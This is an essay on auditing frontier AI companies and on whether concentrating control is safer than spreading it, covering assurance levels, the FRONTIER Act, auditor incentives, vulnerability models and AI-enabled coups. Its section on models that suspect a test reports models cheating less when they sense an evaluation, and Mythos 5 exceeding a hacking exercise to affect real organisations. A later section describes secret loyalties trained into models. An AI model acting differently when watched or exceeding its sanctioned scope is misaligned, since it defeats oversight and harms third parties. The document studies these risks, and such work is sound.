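Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much access auditors have. With black-box access, auditors can send requests to a model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

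| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What it could detect | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
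| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of compute use, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, staff ignoring company policy | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
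| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, several separate audit teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

The biggest difference is between the second and third levels. Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so their work suits a company that is honest but careless. Honest carelessness probably explains many safety failures. But the public most needs an audit when a company has a strong reason to hide something, for example just before a very profitable release.

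The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it said AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4, the top level, is meant to be strong enough for an agreement between the United States and China, and would need much of the same equipment as treaty inspections.

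Finding enough experts and persuading companies to let them in are bigger obstacles to independent audits than money. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years could pay for a $5 million yearly audit with about 0.15% of that budget.

### How outsiders could get access safely

Companies worry that auditors will leak their weights or trade secrets. Auditors worry that companies will see the test questions and train their models to pass. Drawing on the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues describe, an audit could deal with both problems roughly like this:

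1. The two sides sign a contract that sets out what the auditors may see and the penalties for leaking it.
2. The auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored computers. Only a few of them see the most sensitive material.
3. They run their tests in a sealed computing environment. The company can't read the questions, and the auditors can't copy the weights.
4. They take away the results, after someone has checked these for secrets.
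5. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors say so and count it against the company.

Companies already use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's books before a merger. The sealed environment is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have tried one built by the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

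Anthropic has also started to let evaluators work inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

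Anthropic can remove confidential information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. Anthropic did allow METR to disclose these redactions.

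The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had the opposite problem, because it relied on a single internal document. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, though it could have blocked the review entirely. Deeper audits will probably tend to have more redactions, because they find more that a company has good reason to keep secret. Readers then have to trust the auditors' judgement, which is hard when much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, as METR acknowledges.

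*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR doesn't deserve the trust placed in it. It has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and its office is in a research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. METR disclosed these ties itself, and they would be hard to avoid altogether, because almost anyone qualified to audit a frontier company will know people who work at one. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, a problem only a law can fix.

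### The FRONTIER Act's auditors

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of audit. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its published safety plan. The largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their plans and safeguards were good enough. The second requirement would apply to developers above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

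The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the proposed fixes were enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. These requirements would cover models that a company used only internally.

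The bill, however, treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but whether faster medical research justifies that chance is a political question, and an organisation hired by the developer is a poor choice to answer it. Congress or a regulator could instead set a maximum level of risk, and auditors could assess whether a model exceeds it.

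The bill would let the government act on audit findings. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, during which courts could rarely intervene. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would come too late to contain an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

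The bill's prospects are uncertain. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It is a smaller version of the proposed Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Like the bills on DNA screening, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

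### Other rules and proposals

California's main frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither requires companies to hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, so a weak federal system could prevent a state from creating a stronger one.

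The European Union goes further with its code of practice for the most capable models, which asks companies to use independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta has refused, but the law behind it is compulsory. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and, since August 2026, can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the two American state laws fully cover only information security.

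The US government's approach has so far been voluntary. Under a June 2026 order, companies can submit models for federal review before release. Government reviewers may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that private auditors can't, so an honest company has good reason to take part, but a company that expects a bad result can decline. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, though anything from a short test to a team based at the company could satisfy that pledge.

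Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman, has proposed an oversight body that the industry would fund. Collective funding is better than having each company pay its own auditor, since no single company could punish the body for a bad report. The companies could still weaken it together by keeping its budget small. American brokerage firms similarly fund a regulator, FINRA, but a government agency supervises it and brokers can't simply leave.

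### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors sent their reports to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial published in 2013.

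They took 473 factories and randomly put about half into the new system. The rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

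Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

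The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a typical factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile. This modest fall came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose once the regulator knew what they were emitting.

The trial shows that auditors' incentives can corrupt an audit system almost completely, even when what they measure is simple. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

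### Auditing a market with about five clients

Perhaps five companies would need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, and such a small market makes dishonesty more tempting. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients of equal value, and one of them will leave if it gets a bad report. Lying keeps that client, but if anyone finds out, the auditor loses its licence and all *n* clients. Lying then pays whenever:

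chance of discovery < 1 ÷ *n*

A 1% chance of discovery is enough to make lying not worth the risk for an accounting firm with 500 clients, but for an auditor with five clients the chance must be above 20%. This model is crude, since some auditors are honest whatever the incentives, but it explains why reputation protects the public less in a small market.

The usual rules on independence are also hard to apply. In other fields, an auditor is often considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier companies paying equal amounts would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also do other kinds of work.

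Gujarat's central fund would be the easiest part of its system to apply to AI companies. The government could charge the five companies a fee and pay the auditors itself, which would remove most of the auditors' reason to please the companies. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026, but the FRONTIER Act would still let each developer choose its verifier. The bill bans payments that depend on results, but only for the yearly compliance audits, and it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

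Random assignment would help less, because a handful of auditors would keep meeting the same few companies and might hope to work for them. Repeat measurements would be valuable but harder. Two engineers sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams testing the same model may disagree because one is better at drawing out its abilities. The bill allows the government to order a second assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and the government should probably do this at random instead of waiting until it suspects a problem.

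The verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits. After a disaster, victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a verifier had caused it by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take the job, since one claim could bankrupt them. But this immunity would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work, and a government with only two or three verifiers to choose from would hesitate to revoke a licence.

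A small market makes intensive supervision affordable. If a permanent team cost $5 million a year, placing one at each of the five companies would cost $25 million a year. Bank regulators already place resident examiners in the largest American banks.

### Models that suspect a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. AI models can also behave differently in a test, even without being programmed to, because their training data includes a great deal of text about AI evaluations and test scenarios often look artificial.

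Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An auditor therefore can't assume that the model's behaviour in the test was its ordinary behaviour, though it may have behaved as usual even in the runs where it considered this.

Other evidence suggests that models do behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.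 The exact figures are tentative because the work took a couple of days and used only one, very obvious trap.

In Anthropic's own audits, analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings also linked awareness of a test to a real choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

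A worst case shows how much could be at stake. If an auditor runs a test *n* times and sees no bad behaviour, the highest true rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model behaves well in all 1,000 test runs, the auditor can say that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such situations. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of runs and always behaved well when it did, only the other 40 runs would reveal anything about its normal conduct, and the limit would rise to about 7.2%. The auditor should therefore conclude only that the model behaved well in tests it may have recognised.

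Bad behaviour in a test is evidence against a model even if the model suspected it was being tested. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators not to dismiss such behaviour just because a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

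A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Auditors can reduce this problem by studying records of real use or building tests from them. With access to the model's internals, they can also look for signs that it suspects a test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. That access requires at least AAL-2, which is a good argument against settling for black-box tests. Many other findings, such as whether a company guards its weights, follows its release procedure or hides test results, depend on people and records, so auditors can establish them even if the model suspects a test.

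### Government or private auditors

Government auditors don't need to please a client, and they can have legal powers and access to secret intelligence. They also make mistakes, as AISI did in its experiment, though AISI published a report on what went wrong. A private tester that needed another contract from the company would have had more reason to keep quiet. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a government that wants its own country to win an AI race, or its army to use a model, also has a conflict of interest.

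Private auditors can hire faster than governments and change their methods without waiting for new regulations, but they need to be audited too. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Arthur Andersen, the energy company's auditor, had also been earning millions from it as a consultant. A government could also test auditors with models whose faults it already knows, much as NIST will test DNA screeners. It is probably most sensible for the government to assign, pay and check the auditors, and for private organisations to do most of the technical work.

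Even independent auditors can complete a checklist without testing whether a company is safe. Before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, auditors had inspected garment factories inside it. They checked matters such as working conditions, but not whether the building was structurally sound. AI audits could fail in the same way, because it is much easier to confirm that a company has a safety committee than to find out whether it has ever stopped anything.

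AI companies update their models so quickly that a six-monthly audit report could easily describe a model most customers no longer use. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's approval lapse automatically when a model or its safeguards change significantly. They would also let auditors choose their own tests, since a company can prepare for a fixed list.

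Outsiders would struggle to tell whether AI audits had become a formality. In Gujarat, hundreds of pollution readings just below the legal limit revealed that auditors were filing false reports, but five AI companies are too few to show such a pattern. Regulators could instead publish how often an audit delayed a release, forced a repair or overturned a company's own result. If none of these had happened after several years and dozens of models, the most likely explanation would be that the auditors weren't looking hard enough.

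## Is it safer to concentrate control or to spread it?

Concentrating control is safer when very many people could cause a catastrophe, and spreading it is safer when only a few could. Each additional person with a dangerous ability adds some risk, while the risk that a single controller goes badly wrong stays roughly the same however many people it controls. Nobody knows how large that risk is, and the choice also depends heavily on whether people could recover from the controller's failure. Several proposals therefore try to get most of the protection without a single controller, either by dividing authority between bodies that can block one another or by limiting what an authority can see and how long its powers last.

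### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for concentrating control comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits this more to luck than to careful policy, and points out that people can't uninvent a technology.

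Nuclear bombs are hard to make, but the physicist Leo Szilard couldn't have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to build one. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because physics students would have rediscovered it, and they could not have confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and others would have done the same.

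The general argument goes like this:

1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.
2. This happens by default in a "semi-anarchic" world like the present one. States can't reliably stop individuals before they commit a terrible crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
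3. To be safe from whatever the urn contains, civilisation has to leave that condition.
4. The only general ways to leave it are much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

Bostrom treats step 1 as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which need different remedies.

| Type | Example | Who causes the damage | What would prevent it |
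|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | A few people with extreme motives | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Whichever country strikes first wins a nuclear war | A few powerful states with a strong reason to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | Millions of people who each do slight damage for ordinary reasons | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
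| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Responsible people who miscalculate | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

A race to build superintelligence could belong to type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between releasing an unsafe AI and losing to somebody more reckless.

He reaches step 4 by ruling out the alternatives. Halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails when other people can make the same discovery, and people who don't mind dying can't be deterred. Reducing the number of people who want destruction helps little. Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill anywhere from a million people to nearly everyone, and each power of ten in that range is equally likely. The range covers about four powers of ten, and halving the number of would-be killers offsets only 0.3 of a power of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2). Halving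 their number would therefore prevent devastation in about 8% of cases, which fits his estimate of 5–10%.

Policing that could stop every such person would be extremely intrusive. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would check anything it flagged. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would need equally reliable policing, and other states would have grounds to compel a country that refused.

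A surveillance system of this kind would also take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread in days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", where someone could impose tyranny just by switching the system on. He deliberately says little about such drawbacks, and concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason in favour of stronger policing and governance.

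### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that a fair comparison needs to look as hard for new dangers from governance as for new benefits. He also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable, because he has never seen a data series showing small groups growing deadlier. He quotes a rough check by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

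This is good evidence about guns and bombs, but there would be no trend before a sudden discovery. Viruses also differ from both because they copy themselves. Hanson's other worry is harder to answer. He warns that "bad cases make bad law", and that it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more governance against one that calls for less. A permanent world tyranny is as extreme a scenario as home-made nuclear weapons, so policy based on only one of them will be unbalanced.

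Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and questions whether technological development has to continue. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, but most of them would lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill huge numbers of people, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people. This record would be less reassuring if AI supplied the missing skill.

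In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies before they are invented. Researchers could map how technologies depend on one another, locate the dangerous ones, and avoid them before anybody needs policing. A rough map seems feasible, since people did foresee engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. But a map detailed enough to help researchers avoid dangerous technologies would also help an attacker find them.

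He adds that totalitarian rule makes some people want destruction. He names this effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo formed in a democracy. But the effect would matter if it were real. For example, a surveillance state that stopped 90% of attacks but tripled the number of people attempting them would reduce the danger by only 70%.

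The hypothesis also depends on defences staying weak. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. If clean air and good respirators were widespread, for example, many engineered viruses would no longer be black balls. But he doubts that speeding up protective technology, the central idea of d/acc, can work where destruction has a lasting advantage.

### How many actors are too many?

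Suppose *N* actors could each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.1%, the total is about 0.5% a year for five actors and 63% for 1,000.

Now suppose a single controller could stop all of them but might itself fail disastrously, through a terrible mistake, capture by a small faction or a slide into tyranny. Central control breaks even when the controller's yearly chance of failure is:

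chance of a catastrophe without the controller × (harm from a catastrophe ÷ harm from the controller's failure)

| Capable actors | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Break-even if both harms are equal | Break-even if the controller's failure is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% | 6.3% |

If the harms were equal, a controller with a 1% chance of failing each year would need to restrain more than about ten actors to be worth having. Even 1% a year is a lot, since it compounds to about 39% over 50 years.

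A controller's failure might be worse mainly because it could be permanent. Nazi rule over Germany ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world tyranny would have no foreign enemies. If a catastrophe deprived the world of 25 good years and a tyranny deprived it of 250, the last column would apply. Extinction would be worse than tyranny, because people living under a tyrant may eventually get rid of him. Someone who mainly fears extinction should therefore accept a riskier controller than someone who mainly fears a pandemic that most people survive.

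The calculation also assumes that the actors are independent. If half of each actor's risk came from a shared cause, such as a flaw in an AI model they all used, the total risk for 1,000 actors would fall from 63% to about 39%. But if the shared cause occurred, all the actors would fail at once and none could help the others. Actors can also restrain one another. If the others stopped nine out of ten attempts, the total risk would fall from 63% to 9.5%.

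These numbers are invented, and small changes to *p* change the answer a lot, but they still suggest different policies for different technologies. Perhaps five companies train the most advanced AI models, so merging them into one project would be safer only if its owner were remarkably trustworthy. The case for central checks is stronger for DNA, because thousands of laboratories can order it. Those checks needn't come with general power over the laboratories, because screening DNA orders reduces the number of people who can make a dangerous virus and doesn't require monitoring anything else they do.

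### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can make dangerous decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. The member with the most optimistic estimate of an action's value acts, so the group acts too often.

Suppose that releasing an AI model's weights would do one unit of harm, and that each developer who could release such a model judges the effect with a random error whose standard deviation is also one unit. Once one developer publishes the weights, the others can't prevent the harm by holding back. A single developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50% with four developers and 58% with five.

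One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so earlier but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same problem occurs in reverse when any member can block a decision, so agreements that protect against hasty action can also prevent useful action. If five governments each hold a veto and judge a good proposal with the same error, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it by honest mistake. The UN Security Council has five veto holders, and the Biological Weapons Convention's working group needs consensus among far more members.

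Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their evidence, require a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or hold a majority vote. In the five-developer example, a majority would wrongly favour release only about 3% of the time, compared with 16% for a single ruler, so the example supports shared decisions better than it supports rule by one person. The advantage shrinks if the voters rely on the same mistaken evidence.

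The paper admits that history doesn't clearly support more conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on this point. Successful rebels may be easier to remember, as the first paper says, and people in the past may have deferred too much to authority. A sensible rule would depend on how bad the worst outcome could be. Acting alone is easier to defend when other people can limit the damage from a mistake, which is possible with most publications but not with a contagious virus.

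### Why rivals cut corners

Rivals can also make each other more reckless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a random level of ability, between zero and some maximum.
2. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so precautions slow it down.
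4. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.

"Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, each settles on this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = maximum ability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

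With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it risks less by cutting corners and gains just as much from moving ahead. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum ability is 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows anyone's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everyone knows everyone's ability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows anyone's ability | 0% | 60% |
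| Enmity 0.5, everyone knows everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With a maximum ability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the danger falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has no regulators and no second chances, but the effect of information still deserves attention. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, which is an argument for reporting AI capabilities to a neutral body before telling competitors. Reducing enmity also helps in every version of the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through joint projects and shared discoveries.

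But the model treats a working AI as a success no matter who owns it, except that the losing teams are disappointed. It can't show whether merging the teams would be safe, because it leaves out what the owner of the only powerful AI might do with it.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research institute Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed help from soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and police, a leader would no longer need their consent.

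Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to later models it helped build, including any that armies bought. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's and use it for hacking, persuasion and planning. These methods could also be combined.

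A single national AI project would make all of this easier. Every ministry and army unit would use versions of the same model, so one hidden instruction could reach them all, and no rival company would have a comparable model that could help find it. Secrecy helps protect the weights from theft, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice a plot.

The argument depends on AI that can replace a state's workforce, including people who carry weapons. AI is some way from replacing soldiers but much closer to replacing programmers and analysts. An attempted coup might also fail because the AI refused to take part, but this protects people only if the developer trained it to refuse and nobody has secretly changed it.

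In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and stop it.

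The estimates are largely gut feeling, and their ranges are wide. The 8% figure is less useful than the reason for it, which is that a company is less dangerous because somebody stronger is watching it. A government that took over all advanced AI would have nobody stronger watching it at home, and a world authority would have nobody stronger watching it anywhere.

AI could also make existing dictatorships harder to remove. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that dictators tend to hire loyal mediocrities, and so govern badly, because capable subordinates are the ones most able to overthrow them. Dictators could use AI to monitor their subordinates more closely or replace them. Gunitsky doubts it will be so easy, and he retells a Stanisław Lem story in which a paranoid king merges with his whole capital and then his own dreams conspire against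 him.

Other political scientists also see limits to how much AI helps autocrats. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that it has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, though many people expect it to be decisive. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that it gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists to organise and expose corruption. Activists benefit only if they have access to good AI, which a central controller could withdraw.

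### Surveillance and its mistakes

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous number of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants, which together made one for every 60 citizens. Even so, much of what they collected went unread. AI removes most of this limit on surveillance because it can listen to every recording.

Even very accurate surveillance would flag many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass murder, and a worldwide system catches them all but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each year. It would flag about 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people, or 100 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would accept jailing innocent people at that ratio once a few cities had been destroyed. He may be right about the public, which is a good reason to set limits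 on surveillance before an emergency.

Democracies misuse surveillance as well. In an opinion released in 2023, a court found that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database more than 278,000 times. The searches covered protesters, crime victims and 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress. The bureau tightened its rules, and improper searches fell sharply. The public learned of the misuse because a court could see the records and the government released the court's opinion. A controller that answers to nobody would have no reason to let a court see its records or to release the findings.

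Concentrated power also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. From 1948 until the mid-1960s, the Soviet government effectively banned genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories. Soviet biologists could recover partly because research had continued abroad. A world authority that made the same mistake would have no foreign science to learn from, and might never discover its error.

Experts do make large mistakes even when they have every reason to be careful. Bostrom recalls an American nuclear test in 1954 that scientists expected to release 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. He grants that a world government would be a "single point of failure" and might prevent experiments that could show a better way to govern.

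Competition between countries has the opposite weakness, since it can correct only mistakes that somebody survives. The world can compare 190 education policies and keep the best, but if it tried 190 policies on engineered pandemics, the worst one would determine the outcome for everyone.

### Dividing the authority

One way to limit a powerful authority is to require several independent bodies to agree before it acts. Suppose each body has a 1% chance per year of becoming corrupt and a 5% chance of being absent or wrongly refusing in a real emergency.

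| Who has to agree | Yearly chance that corrupt holders can misuse the power | Chance that it fails in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
| All three holders | One in a million | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree protects better than a single holder against both misuse and one person blocking a decision. Buterin's emergency brake on AI chips would require all three holders to agree to keep the chips running, so it is well protected against anyone secretly keeping them on, but any one holder could stop them all. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, has used a less demanding rule for its master security key, which takes at least three of seven trusted people to operate.

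These figures also assume that the three holders are independent. If one president appointed all three, or all three relied on the same AI adviser, corrupting that president or adviser could be enough, and the risk would return to about 1%. Independence requires separate funding, separate appointments and preferably different countries, which makes quick decisions harder.

### Several projects that check each other

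A small number of AI projects with similar abilities could restrain one another. In 2024, Forethought leaned against merging Western countries' leading AI projects, largely because of the danger of concentrating power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties, train models to refuse to help with coups, and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI from more than one supplier.

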